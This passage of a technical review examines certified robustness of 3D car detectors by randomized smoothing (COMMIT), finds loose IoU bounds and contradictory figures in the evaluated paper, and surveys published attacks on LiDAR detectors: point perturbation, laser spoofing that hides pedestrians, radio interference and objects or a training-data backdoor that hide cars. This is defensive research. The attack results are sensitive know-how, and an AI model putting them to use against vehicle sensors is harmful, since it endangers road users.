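Suppose both noise levels are 0.25, and the largest changes within an interval are 0.15 for the image and 0.20 for the points. The ratios of change to noise level are 0.6 and 0.8, so *e* = √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1. The smoothed detector's confidence anywhere in this interval is then at least the 15.9th percentile of the confidences at the grid position.

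COMMIT estimates that percentile from 1,000 noisy copies. It allows a total error probability of 5% across all 600 intervals, or about 0.008% for each. About 159 of the 1,000 copies should score below the 15.9th percentile, but to stay within the error limit, COMMIT has to use about the 117th lowest score as its lower bound. If that score is at least 0.8, the interval passes. The certified confidence for the whole range is the lowest of the intervals' bounds.

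The calculation for the box is similar. For each of its seven numbers, COMMIT takes a low and a high percentile, which together give an interval for the smoothed value. With *e* = 1, these are about the 117th lowest and 117th highest of the 1,000 values. If the program assigns infinite values to copies without a box, as Chiang and colleagues do, the upper bounds are finite only if the detector misses the car in at most 116 copies.

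If the point coordinates are in metres, σₚ = 0.25 moves each point by about 40 cm on average, more than the width of two PointPillars grid squares. For the distance tests, Huang and colleagues doubled both noise levels to 0.5. More noise makes *e* smaller for the same physical change, but it also makes the detector's outputs vary more.

Huang and colleagues trained their detectors on noisy data to cope with this. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists such training as one of smoothing's two main limitations, because it takes time, reduces accuracy on clean data and means that an existing model can't be certified without retraining.

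### From seven intervals to one IoU

The last step turns the seven intervals into a guaranteed minimum IoU for a box that can rotate. COMMIT finds a lower bound on the overlap and an upper bound on the union, then divides the first by the second.

To find the minimum overlap, the method starts with the smallest possible box. It draws the convex hull, seen from above, of that box in every position and heading it could have. Any part of the box that misses the true car must lie in the part of the hull outside the car. The overlap on the ground is therefore at least the box's area minus the area of that outside part. Multiplying this by the smallest possible vertical overlap gives a minimum overlap volume.

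The union is the sum of the two boxes' volumes minus the volume of their overlap. To bound the union, COMMIT takes the largest possible box and bounds its overlap with the other box in the same way.

If the predicted box certainly has the right size and height, the result is simple. Let *A* be the area of the car seen from above and *H* the area of the hull, and suppose the hull contains the whole car. Then

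IoU ≥ (2*A* − *H*) / *H*

For a car 4.0 m long and 1.8 m wide, *A* is 7.2 m². If the centre could be up to 10 cm off in both directions, the hull measures 4.2 m by 2.0 m, or 8.4 m², and the guaranteed IoU is 6.0/8.4 = 0.71. The table compares such bounds with the true worst case for the same car.

| Possible error | Guaranteed IoU | True worst IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, 10 cm in each direction | 0.71 | 0.85 |
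| Centre, 20 cm in each direction | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Heading, 5° either way | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Centre, 10 cm, and heading, 5° | 0.42 | 0.84 |

The bound is loose because the hull extends past the car on every side. A box can't be both too far forward and too far back, but the bound subtracts the area at both ends. In the last row, the box always passes KITTI's 0.7 threshold for cars, but COMMIT could not certify even 0.5.

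This loss comes from the geometric bound rather than from noise or sampling, so a tighter bound would help without any more runs of the detector. For example, COMMIT could divide the intervals for the heading and the centre into smaller pieces, compute a bound for each, and keep the lowest.

Headings can also be a problem because angles wrap around at 360°. Headings of 1° and 359° differ by only 2°, but as ordinary numbers they are 358 apart. If the predictions for the noisy copies are split between them, the interval covers nearly the full circle and the certificate fails. Measuring angles from the expected heading would avoid this.

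### How far 1,000 samples can reach

The number of samples limits how large a change COMMIT can certify. The lowest bound it can take from 1,000 copies is the lowest value among them. That bound is wrong if all 1,000 values lie above the true percentile *p*, which has probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. To keep that probability below 0.05/600, *p* must be at least 0.93%. Since Φ(−2.35) is about 0.93%, no valid bound from these samples can cover an *e* above about 2.35, however good the detector is.

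With a noise level of 0.25, this is an ℓ2 change of about 0.59 if only one sensor's input changes. The next table shows how the limit depends on the number of samples, with 600 intervals and a total error of 5%.

| Samples per interval | Largest *e* | Largest ℓ2 change at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.34 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 2.35 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 3.11 | 0.78 |
| 100,000 | 3.74 | 0.93 |

A change of 0.59 is small. Spread evenly over the 16,704 values in one of Huang and colleagues' images, it changes each value by about 0.0046 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly more than one brightness step. The noise typically moves the image by about 32, which is 55 times as far. In a point cloud, a change of 0.59 could be one point moving 59 cm or 100 points moving 5.9 cm each.

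A finer grid can cover a larger range with less extra computation than taking more samples. Doubling the number of intervals to 1,200 doubles the computation and halves *e* if the input changes smoothly. It only lowers the limit on *e* from 2.35 to 2.33, because each interval gets a smaller share of the error. Taking the noisy samples in the middle of each interval, instead of at one end as COMMIT does, would have almost the same effect without any extra runs of the detector.

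Images with sharp edges benefit less from smaller steps. When a car turns slightly, some pixels along its outline switch from car to background. Halving the step halves the number of pixels that switch, but each one still changes by the same amount, so the ℓ2 distance falls by only 29%. A jump of 0.6 in a single colour value between the two ends of an interval exceeds the limit.

### What the proof assumes

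COMMIT never examines the images between two grid positions. It assumes that within a small enough interval, no two images differ by more than the images at the interval's ends, and it assumes the same for point clouds. Huang and colleagues call this the fine partition assumption.

It can fail if something appears briefly inside an interval. Suppose a window reflects the sun when the car has turned by 0.05°, but not at 0° or 0.1°. The images at the two ends are almost identical, so COMMIT computes a small *e*, although the image with the reflection is very different from both. The certificate would then cover an image for which the proof doesn't hold.

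Huang and colleagues say that the assumption is hard to prove, so they test it on samples. They chose random pairs of images from intervals of 0.06° and 7 cm, at six of the places where they had put the vehicle. The distance between the images at the ends of each interval was large enough to bound the distances within the pairs they plotted. This supports the assumption for images, but the rotation certificates use wider steps of 0.1°, and the plots include no point clouds.

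The theorem also has a smaller gap. It measures the distance to the nearest grid position separately for the image and the point cloud, but the proof needs a single grid position that is close for both. COMMIT's calculation avoids this problem because it uses the same end of the interval for both sensors.

Point clouds raise a more serious difficulty because *M*ₚ requires both scans to have the same number of points in matching order. Huang and colleagues describe the points as unordered but represent them as a 3-by-*N* array, so *M*ₚ compares each point in one scan with the point at the same index in the other.

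This works well if the same points turn with the car. Suppose the car has 2,000 points at a typical distance of 1.5 m from its axis. A turn of 0.1° moves each point by about 2.6 mm, for a total ℓ2 distance of 0.12 m. With σₚ = 0.25, this contributes only 0.47 to *e*. Moving the whole car 1 cm further away gives a total distance of 0.45 m, which contributes 0.89 at the higher noise level of σₚ = 0.5.

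When the car turns, a real LiDAR sensor doesn't keep measuring the same points on it, because the beams keep their directions. A beam that hits the edge of the bumper at one angle may miss it at the next and hit a wall 20 m behind. The measured point then moves 20 m, which makes *e* at least 80. If the beam hits nothing, the point disappears and the two arrays have different lengths.

The theorem gives no rule for matching points in such cases. COMMIT certified SECOND, which uses only LiDAR, for some rotations, so the distances in that calculation must have left out any large jumps. This must be either because the simulated points turned with the car or because of how the program matched them.

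Since most detectors ignore the order of the points, a program could look for the matching that gives the smallest distance. This still wouldn't deal with points that appear or disappear. PointGuard's random subsampling can handle a few of these, but not small movements of every point. A certificate for a turned car in a real scan would probably need both random noise and random subsampling.

The transformation must also be deterministic, meaning each angle gives exactly one image and one point cloud. In a simulator, the user can hold everything except the car fixed, but on a road the light, sensor noise and other traffic also change, so the view at a given angle never exactly matches the one used for the certificate.

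### Is the error really 5%?

For detection, COMMIT needs one lower bound per interval, so dividing the 5% error among 600 intervals is correct. The chance that at least one bound fails is at most the sum of each bound's chance of failing.

The box needs more bounds, 14 per interval, because each of its seven numbers has a lower and an upper limit. COMMIT's pseudocode divides the 5% allowed error only by the number of intervals and uses the same two ranks for all seven numbers. With 600 intervals, there are 14 × 600 = 8,400 bounds, each allowed to fail with probability 0.05/600, so the allowed failure probabilities add up to 70% instead of 5%.

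The stated 95% confidence doesn't follow from the calculation, but this doesn't mean that 70% of the IoU certificates are wrong. All 14 bounds in an interval come from the same 1,000 copies, so they will often fail together, and one slightly wrong bound doesn't necessarily make the final IoU wrong.

The correction would weaken the results only slightly. Dividing the error by 8,400 would replace the 117th lowest value with about the 110th when *e* = 1, and would lower the limit on *e* from 2.35 to 2.26.

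The pseudocode also appears to contain a misprint. It treats α as a probability of error when dividing the error among the intervals, but as a confidence level when choosing the ranks. Followed literally with *e* = 1, it would pick roughly the 200th lowest score instead of the correct 117th, and the resulting lower bound would usually be too high. Checking whether this affected the experiments would require the code that produced the results.

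### What the vehicle would have to run

*Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, explains that smoothing certifies the smoothed model, not the original. COMMIT's certificate therefore doesn't cover a vehicle running the original CLOCs. To be covered, the vehicle has to add the noise and take the median for every frame.

COMMIT usually needs around 100 runs for each frame. If one run takes 20 milliseconds, 100 runs in sequence take two seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 28 m. Doing the runs in parallel would reduce the delay but need far more computing power.

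The certificate covers the true median, but the median of 100 copies is also only an estimate, and it falls below the true 40th percentile about 3% of the time. To allow for this, engineers could certify the 40th percentile instead of the median. For *e* = 1, this replaces the 15.9th percentile with the 10.5th, so the detector has to give good results in a larger share of the noisy copies.

Certification is much slower, but it is done before the vehicle is on the road. For rotation, COMMIT runs the detector 600,000 times per scene. At 20 milliseconds per run, that takes more than three hours per scene, or nearly nine days for all 62 scenes. Even with a faster computer, a vehicle could not repeat the calculation for a new scene as it drives, because the calculation requires knowing how the car ahead would look from every angle on the grid.

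*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls the time needed for prediction and certification the main weakness of randomized smoothing. *RRISE* (2026) reviews ways to reduce this time for classifiers, such as using fewer samples for easy inputs or reusing results from similar models. Most still run the model on noisy copies of each new input.

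*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) goes further and reduces the number of runs per input from 2,000 to 51. It still uses 50 runs to choose the label, but only one to certify it. In return, the guarantee becomes marginal, meaning its error probability is averaged over many inputs and may be higher for a particular one. The 50 runs needed to choose the label would still be a problem for a vehicle.

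Another option, which would need no sampling, is to build a network whose output can't change much faster than its input. *LipSSD* does this for an image detector. It takes about twice as long to train as an ordinary detector, but no longer to run. On KITTI's camera images, an attack of ℓ2 size 1 aimed at the box positions left it with an average precision of 70%, compared with 28% for the ordinary version. So far, this kind of network has produced certificates for classification and for labelling individual pixels, but not for detection.

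## How close are certified bounds to attacks on the same 3D detectors?

When Huang and colleagues tested COMMIT, the certified rate for detecting a rotated car was often identical to the rate under attack. For the accuracy of the car's bounding box, the two rates were often far apart, in some cases 0% certified and 100% under attack. Such a gap can come from a loose bound or a weak attack, and the results are detailed enough to judge which is more likely. Some of the published figures contradict each other, so not every result is usable.

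### The experiment

Huang and colleagues built their scenes in the driving simulator CARLA, placing the vehicle at 15 random spots in one simulated town with another car ahead of it. In 62 scenes the car ahead could turn by up to 30° either way, and in another 62 it could stand anywhere from 10 to 15 m away. The scenes differ in that car's colour and in whether buildings or pedestrians are nearby.

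The angle limit is 30° because a car changing lanes usually turns less than that. The distances start at 10 m because the detectors always placed closer cars accurately, and stop at 15 m because every detector was much worse by that distance. At 50 km/h, a vehicle covers 15 m in about one second.

Of the five detectors tested, MonoCon uses only the camera, SECOND uses only the LiDAR, and CLOCs, FocalsConv and MVX-Net use both. All five scored 100% before any attack.

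For each scene, the attack searches 6,000 angles, 0.01° apart, or 5,000 distances, 1 mm apart, and keeps the worst result. This grid is ten times finer than the one COMMIT uses for its certificates. Huang and colleagues attacked both the original detectors and the smoothed versions that the certificates cover.

The next table shows the percentage of scenes that passed when the car could turn by up to 30°. Detection requires a confidence of at least 0.8, and box accuracy requires an IoU of at least 0.5.

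| Detector | Detection: original, attacked | Detection: smoothed, attacked | Detection: certified | IoU: original, attacked | IoU: smoothed, attacked | IoU: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | 32.3 | 80.6 | 75.8 | 0 | 3.2 | 0 |
| SECOND | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 51.6 | 54.8 | 0 |
| CLOCs | 3.2 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 80.6 | 98.4 | 53.2 |
| FocalsConv | 98.4 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MVX-Net | 3.2 | 93.5 | 99.7 | 75.8 | 100 | 0 |

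These are the results for distances from 10 to 15 m:

| Detector | Detection: original, attacked | Detection: smoothed, attacked | Detection: certified | IoU: original, attacked | IoU: smoothed, attacked | IoU: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | 27.4 | 27.4 | 27.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| SECOND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80.6 | 80.6 | 0 |
| CLOCs | 64.5 | 83.9 | 61.3 | 80.6 | 80.6 | 48.4 |
| FocalsConv | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |
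| MVX-Net | 21.0 | 95.2 | 85.5 | 96.8 | 100 | 0 |

In their introduction, Huang and colleagues report certified detection in every scene and a certified IoU of at least 0.5 in 53% of scenes, for turns of up to 30°. These results come from different detectors. FocalsConv has certified detection in every scene, but no scene with a certified IoU of at least 0.5. CLOCs reaches that IoU in 33 of 62 scenes and has certified detection in 31, so between 2 and 31 scenes have both.

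### Why detection bounds are often tight

The full results cover five angle ranges and five distance ranges for each detector. For detection, the certified rate equals the smoothed detector's rate under attack in 19 of 25 cases for rotation and 10 of 25 for distance. Thirteen of these 29 ties are at 0%, where the attack succeeded in every scene, leaving nothing to certify. The other 16 are more informative because the certificate covers every scene that survived the attack.

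Detection bounds can be tight because they depend only on whether a confidence score clears a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8, the smoothed detector's lowest confidence in a scene is 0.95, and COMMIT can guarantee only 0.88. The bound is loose by 0.07, but the scene still passes. If the lowest confidence is 0.6, the attack finds the failure. A scene stays undecided only if the threshold lies between the guaranteed confidence and the true lowest confidence.

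Very few CLOCs scenes survived the rotation attack without being certified. For rotations of up to 30°, Huang and colleagues certified 61, 42 and 31 scenes at confidence thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, while 61, 43 and 31 survived the attack.

The bounds are looser for distance. With the car 10 to 12 m away, smoothed FocalsConv kept a confidence of 0.8 under attack in 60 scenes, but only 3 scenes are certified at that threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, 49 are certified, so in 46 scenes the guaranteed confidence is between 0.5 and 0.8. Part of the reason may be that a 1 cm step moves the whole car, which uses up more of the change the certificate allows than a 0.1° turn does.

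### When smoothing makes the detector worse

A tight bound is of limited use if the smoothed detector is worse than the original. The table shows the percentage of scenes in which CLOCs detected the car with a confidence of at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues used a noise level of 0.25 for their main rotation results and repeated the test with 0.5.

| Largest turn | Original, attacked | Noise 0.25: attacked | Noise 0.25: certified | Noise 0.5: attacked | Noise 0.5: certified |
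|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 100 | 88.7 | 88.7 | 96.8 | 87.1 |
| 15° | 100 | 66.1 | 66.1 | 95.2 | 87.1 |
| 20° | 100 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
| 25° | 21.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
| 30° | 3.2 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 95.2 | 79.0 |

For turns of up to 20°, the original CLOCs survived the attack in every scene, while the version with a noise level of 0.25 survived in half. Only the 50% rate is proven, so switching to this version for its certificate would halve the survival rate. For turns of up to 30°, the same switch would raise the rate from 3% to 50%.

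The smoothed detector still detects the car in the failed scenes, but the noise mostly lowers its confidence score. At a confidence threshold of 0.2, it passes in 61 of 62 scenes, even for turns of up to 30°. A lower threshold would therefore recover most of the failures, but it would also let through more false detections, which the experiment doesn't measure because it checks only the car ahead.

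Doubling the noise raised CLOCs' rate under attack at 20° from 50% to 95%, and its certified rate from 50% to 79%. But SECOND's certified rate for turns of up to 20° fell from 100% to 23% at a confidence threshold of 0.5.

Huang and colleagues trained a separate version of each detector for each noise level, so the comparison mixes the effects of noise and training. Repeating the training several times would show how much of the difference is due to chance, but they report no repeats.

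### Why the bounds on box accuracy are loose

For IoU, the certified and attacked rates are equal in 8 of 25 cases for rotation and in none for distance. In an extreme example, the smoothed version of FocalsConv kept an IoU of at least 0.5 under attack in all 62 scenes for turns of up to 10°, but COMMIT certified none of them.

A weak attack is an unlikely explanation, because a smoothed detector's output can change only gradually. Suppose a 0.1° change in angle changes the input by one standard deviation of the noise. Every possible angle is within 0.005° of one that the attack tried. If the input changes steadily, it differs by at most a twentieth of a standard deviation between those two angles, so the median output at the untried angle must lie between the 48th and 52nd percentiles of the outputs at the tried one. If sharp edges in the image cause most of the change, the range widens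 to about the 41st to 59th percentiles. The attack is therefore unlikely to miss a large failure, and the attacked rate of a smoothed detector should be close to its true rate.

This argument doesn't apply to the original detectors, whose output can jump between two neighbouring angles. A turn of 0.01° moves a point 1.5 m from the car's axis by only a quarter of a millimetre, so most failures probably span more than one step, though this is unproven.

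That leaves a loose bound as the remaining explanation. For FocalsConv, the bound may be less loose than it appears at an IoU threshold of 0.5, where COMMIT certified 0% of scenes and 100% survived the attack. At a threshold of 0.3, COMMIT certified all 62 scenes, so the guaranteed IoU in each is between 0.3 and 0.5. At 0.8, no scene survived the attack, so the lowest IoU the attack found in each is between 0.5 and 0.8. COMMIT's loose geometric bound alone could explain this gap.

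Huang and colleagues tested on 15 scenes whether a finer grid of certificates would tighten the bound. They divided every range of angles into 600 intervals, which made each interval a third of its former width for turns of up to 10° and two thirds for turns of up to 20°. Only one of the 48 certified rates for these two ranges changed, from none of the scenes to two. Perhaps the input already changed so little within each interval that the limits depended mainly on the number of noisy samples. In that case, more samples would help more than a finer grid.

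Smoothed classifiers have a similar gap between certified and attacked rates. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) addresses it by accounting for how steeply the output can change near each input and computing better confidence intervals. The same ideas might narrow the ranges for a box's position, size and heading, but COMMIT would still lose accuracy when converting those ranges into an IoU.

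### Certified IoU stops at about 0.6

Under rotation, every detector's certified rate falls to zero at an IoU threshold of about 0.6, below the 0.7 that KITTI requires for cars. In the 15-scene test of every detector except MVX-Net, Huang and colleagues certified no scene at 0.7, even for rotations of up to 10°.

The predicted boxes are often better than the certified bounds guarantee. For turns of up to 10°, smoothed CLOCs kept an IoU of at least 0.8 under attack in 61 of 62 scenes. It would probably have met KITTI's requirement in all 61, but COMMIT couldn't certify that for any of them.

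COMMIT's geometric bound can fall below KITTI's IoU threshold of 0.7 even when every possible box would pass. Suppose a car is 4.0 m long and 1.8 m wide, and only the position of its box is uncertain, with the centre up to 15 cm off in each direction. The true worst IoU is 0.79, but COMMIT's bound is 0.59. To certify 0.7, COMMIT would have to reduce the uncertainty to about 10.5 cm. Any uncertainty about the heading or size would make this harder.

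The choice of threshold also matters in ordinary tests. *HERCULES* (2026), a paper on a robot simulator, reports that one of its fusion detectors has an average precision of 56.8% at a loose threshold of 0.5 and 46.7% at a strict threshold of 0.7, on the same real driving data. A certified rate at 0.5 therefore can't be used in place of one at 0.7.

### Figures that contradict each other

For turns of up to 30°, the main table gives smoothed MVX-Net a certified detection rate of 99.71% and a detection rate under attack of 93.55%. The certified rate is a lower bound, so it can't exceed the rate under attack for the same detector. The 93.55% corresponds to 58 of 62 scenes, but 99.71% would be 61.8 scenes, which is impossible because the count must be a whole number.

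The supplement gives different figures for the same test, and they contradict each other even more. The certified rate there is 50% (31 scenes), and the rate under attack is 3.23% (2 scenes). At least 29 scenes would then have been both certified and successfully attacked. COMMIT allows a 5% chance of error per scene, which could explain about three scenes.

The main table's rotation results for MVX-Net match those the supplement lists for a noise level of 0.5, while the other four detectors' results are for 0.25. A mix-up between the two tests would explain why the main table and the supplement disagree, but both would still contain an impossible result.

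At 0.25, the supplement's attacked detection rates for the smoothed MVX-Net are the same as those for the original at every angle and threshold, possibly because someone copied the wrong column. If so, the certificates could still be correct. Checking this would require the results for each scene.

SECOND's results contain another contradiction. In the main table, Huang and colleagues certify an IoU of at least 0.5 in all 62 scenes for turns of up to 10°, but in the test on 15 of those scenes, they report a certified rate of 0% for the same turns, even at a threshold of 0.3. SECOND's certified rate is also 0% throughout the test with a noise level of 0.5, so one set of figures may come from the wrong run.

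Other mismatches affect only the attacked rates:

- For turns of up to 10°, the original SECOND detects the car under attack in 19% of scenes according to the main table, but in 0% according to the appendix.
- For distance, the main table's attacked IoU rates for SECOND are identical to those for CLOCs at every range. The appendix has higher rates for SECOND in most cases.
- For turns of up to 25°, the original MonoCon keeps an IoU of at least 0.5 in 35% of scenes in the main table and 16% in the appendix.

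The appendix also has a row for CLOCs that probably contains a copying error. With a noise level of 0.5, the certified rate at an IoU threshold of 0.5 is 92% for turns of up to 25° and 53% for turns of up to 30°. But all the smoothed detector's figures in the 30° row are the same as those for a noise level of 0.25. At an IoU threshold of 0.3, the certified rate rises from 95% at 25° to 98% at 30°, which should not happen, because a scene that is safe for all turns up to 30° is also safe for all turns up to 25°. The 92% may still be a real improvement over the 68% that CLOCs achieved with less noise.

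The problems with SECOND, MonoCon and CLOCs were in the March 2024 preprint, which didn't include MVX-Net, and were still there when the paper appeared at a major AI conference in 2025. No correction or independent replication appears to have been published.

### Which results are still usable

The main tables contain 100 pairs of certified and attacked rates for smoothed detectors, and only the MVX-Net pair is in an impossible order. This is mildly reassuring at best, because a miscopied number will often leave the order unchanged.

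The rotation results for CLOCs and FocalsConv at a noise level of 0.25 are the most reliable, because they agree between the main table and the appendix and are compatible with the test on 15 scenes. They support the finding that detection bounds can be tight while IoU bounds are loose. Of the eight ties for IoU under rotation, four are at 0% and three are SECOND's disputed results. The other is CLOCs at 10°, where both rates are 100%.

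The claim that fusion detectors are more robust than single-sensor detectors has weaker support. For turns of up to 30°, camera-only MonoCon has a higher certified detection rate than CLOCs (76% against 50%). The ranking also depends on the confidence threshold. For turns of up to 20°, SECOND has a certified rate of 0% at a threshold of 0.8. At a threshold of 0.5, its rate is 100%, compared with 68% for CLOCs. Confidence scores from different networks may not be comparable, so a fairer comparison would set each detector's threshold to give the same number of false positives.

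The 62 scenes are also a small sample, and 40 of them come from four of the 15 spots, with different car colours and surroundings. A rate of 50% across 62 independent scenes would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The real margin is probably wider, because scenes from the same spot are unlikely to be independent.

All the scenes come from the same simulated town as the detectors' training data. MonoCon's average precision on cars is 100% there, compared with 19% on KITTI's real images. In *GeoPillars* (2026), LiDAR detectors trained in CARLA did not transfer usefully to real data. COMMIT's percentages are therefore unlikely to hold for real scans. Huang and colleagues acknowledge in the supplement that they did not test on real vehicles, and they see no technical obstacle to doing so. But COMMIT would need views of the same scene at every angle on its grid, which are hard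 to collect on a road.

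## Which real attacks on 3D detectors fall inside a certificate?

A certificate rules out an attack only if it covers the detector that the vehicle runs, the kind of change the attacker makes and the size of that change. No published certificate covers any of the best-documented attacks on LiDAR detectors. Even the mildest of these attacks, which adds errors of up to 10 cm to measured distances, is about 4 times the size that certificates for classifiers cover and about 50 times the size that those for detectors cover. The most dangerous attacks erase an object from the scan, and no certificate for a LiDAR-only detector could usefully cover them.

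### Attacks on recorded scans

In July 2026, Chandorkar and colleagues published tests of five attacks on four LiDAR detectors, using scans from the public nuScenes and Waymo driving datasets. Two of the detectors, PointPillars and the newer PillarNeSt, group points into pillars. The other two, CenterPoint and the newer FocalFormer3D, use voxels.

Three of the five attacks come from one method, which lowers the detector's confidence by moving, adding or deleting points. A fourth chooses its changes by their effect on features inside the network. These four need full access to the network. The fifth, LiDAttack, is a black-box attack, which uses only the detector's outputs. All five edit recorded scans, so none had to work on a real sensor.

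The table shows how much of its original average precision for cars each detector lost on nuScenes, in percent.

| Attack | CenterPoint | FocalFormer3D | PillarNeSt | PointPillars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving points | 65.5 | 38.9 | 20.2 | 10.0 |
| Adding points | 3.9 | 7.8 | 32.2 | 85.4 |
| Deleting points | 15.1 | 20.6 | 24.6 | 25.9 |
| Targeting internal features | 16.6 | 17.5 | 8.0 | 8.6 |
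| LiDAttack (black-box) | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On Waymo, moving points cost CenterPoint 91.0%, FocalFormer3D 88.5%, PillarNeSt 18.6% and PointPillars 9.4%.

Chandorkar and colleagues attribute the contrast to how the detectors divide space. Pillars are coarse, so small movements matter little, but an added point can change a whole pillar. This explanation is supported by PillarNeSt, which has the same type of detection head as CenterPoint but whose performance dropped much less when points were moved. But the two also have different backbones, so the grid may not be the only cause.

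The attacks often harmed detection of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists more than detection of cars. On nuScenes, moving the points reduced CenterPoint's precision on these classes by 85.8% and FocalFormer3D's by 81.5%. Moving points did about as much damage within 20 m of the vehicle as further away, although nearby objects have many more points.

LiDAttack rarely reduced any detector's performance by more than 2.6%, and Chandorkar and colleagues conclude that the detectors are robust to black-box attacks. That claim is too strong, because a better black-box attack might do more damage.

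They also report success rates for individual objects, counting only those the detector found in the clean scan. An attack succeeds if the detector then gives the object the wrong class or a confidence below 0.15. Averaged over the four detectors, moving points succeeded 70% of the time, and the other three white-box attacks (those with full access to the detector) succeeded 48% to 50% of the time. The low threshold favors the detector. An attack that lowers a car's confidence from 0.9 to 0.2 fails by this definition, but the car would count as lost under COMMIT's usual threshold of 0.8.

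All these figures depend on the attack's budget (the largest change it may make), which Chandorkar and colleagues give only in their appendix. The figures can be compared with a certified rate only if both use the same budget.

### Lasers aimed at a moving car

An attacker on the road has to change what the sensor measures. Laser spoofing does this by sending pulses that the LiDAR records as echoes of its own pulses. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) divides the attacks that hide objects into point-level attacks, which shift or add a few points, and frustum-level attacks, which affect a whole wedge of the sensor's view. Frustum-level attacks are more powerful, but covering such a large area can overheat the attacker's equipment.

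The first physical demonstration of an attack could inject only up to 10 points, according to *Object Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (Hau, Co and colleagues, 2021). That paper's own attack makes some of an object's points appear to be behind it, and was tested only on recorded scans. *Effects of Redundant LiDAR Sensors on Object Hiding Attacks* (Lee, Flinchbaugh and colleagues, 2025) reports that this attack originally had a budget of 200 points and reduced the share of objects found by up to about 65% for one detector and 70% for another.

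In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues moved the test to a private road. A person drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof at up to 60 km/h. A roadside device tracked the sensor from up to 110 m away in an attempt to hide a pedestrian standing beside the lane. The attacker can choose which part of the view to erase, but can't control where each remaining point ends up.

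Sato and colleagues tested two LiDARs, each with its own detector. One LiDAR, the AT128, uses pulse fingerprinting, which helps a sensor reject pulses that aren't its own, so they adapted their attack to it. The table gives the attack's success rate at 60 km/h and how often each detector found the pedestrian without an attack.

| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon: attack success | Livox Horizon: found without attack | AT128: attack success | AT128: found without attack |
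|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 32% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 100% | 72% | 50% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 100% | 50% | 49% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 87% | 53% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 89% | 100% | 70% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 60–70 m | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% |

The Livox results are strong evidence because, between 20 and 40 m, the detector found the pedestrian every time without the attack and almost never with it. The AT128 results are convincing only beyond about 50 m. At 20 to 30 m, its detector missed the pedestrian in 51% of cases with no attack, so a 50% attack success rate may not reflect any effect of the attack.

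The Livox detector also tolerated heavy point loss. Sato and colleagues estimate that the attack had to remove at least 95% of the pedestrian's points to hide the person completely. Beyond 20 m, the attack removed 97% or more.

In a stationary test, the attack kept a version of PointPillars from detecting a car 12 m away, with a 98% success rate over 15 seconds. The attack also made a vehicle driving itself at 5 km/h run into an inflatable car, whereas without the attack the vehicle stopped 7 m before it. That vehicle's software found objects by grouping nearby points, not with a neural network, so the crash is evidence about LiDAR-based driving in general more than about the detectors researchers try to certify.

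Lasers can also add false objects to a LiDAR scan. Sato and colleagues attacked an older LiDAR with a predictable scan pattern, injecting a false wall of about 1,000 points 20 to 30 m ahead of a car travelling at 60 km/h. In a separate test, a self-driving vehicle travelling at 15 km/h stopped for such a wall. Newer LiDARs vary the timing of their pulses, which defeats this kind of injection but not the removal attack.

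### Interference with the sensor's electronics

Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *PhantomLiDAR*, attacked the sensor with radio waves instead of light. In laboratory tests on five commercial LiDARs, they distorted distances, removed points, injected points and switched sensors off. Two sensors lost all their points, and the other three lost only some. Only two switched off, with the antenna within half a metre.

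An attacker can hide a car without aiming precisely, but has to be close. On a campus road, with the vehicles moving at less than 10 km/h and at a range of about 4 m, Jin and colleagues hid the attacker's car in 87.2% of 500 scans while following the victim and in 83.5% of 200 scans from the roadside. They used an older LiDAR, one of the two that lost all their points, so these rates may not apply to newer sensors.

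Injection gave the attacker more control. Jin and colleagues added more than 16,000 points to one scan, compared with about 3,000 for earlier laser attacks on the same sensor, and could arrange points in the shape of a pedestrian. They demonstrated this only in the laboratory.

Distorting distances did the least harm. The attack changed measured distances by up to about 10 cm, so Jin and colleagues added random errors of up to 10 cm to KITTI scans and ran five detectors on them. All five kept more than 92% of their average precision at KITTI's IoU threshold of 0.7. Errors of the same size might cause a much greater loss if an attacker could choose each point's error separately, as happened when Chandorkar and colleagues moved points deliberately. Jin and colleagues' equipment doesn't offer that much control.

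### Objects placed on or near a car

An attacker can also change the scan without electronics, by placing an object where the LiDAR will scan it. *Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares four attacks that hide a car this way. Two put a specially shaped object on the car's roof. A third places ordinary objects, such as boards, at chosen spots around the car. The fourth is a backdoor attack, in which the attacker also tampers with the detector's training data so that a ball on the roof hides the car from the detector.

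In simulated attacks on KITTI scans, PIXOR, a detector that treats LiDAR data like an image, found only 11.0% to 25.6% of the target cars. Zhang and colleagues then repeated two of the attacks on real roads, with cardboard around a parked car or an exercise ball on top of it. They analysed only scans in which the attack had worked, so the road tests measure how well their defence works but not how often the attacks succeed.

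Certification can account for the backdoor because a certificate depends on the trained network's behavior, not on how it was trained. If the perturbation set includes a ball that makes the detector miss the car, a sound verifier can't certify that car, even if nobody suspects that the training data were poisoned.

### Attacking a fusion detector through one sensor

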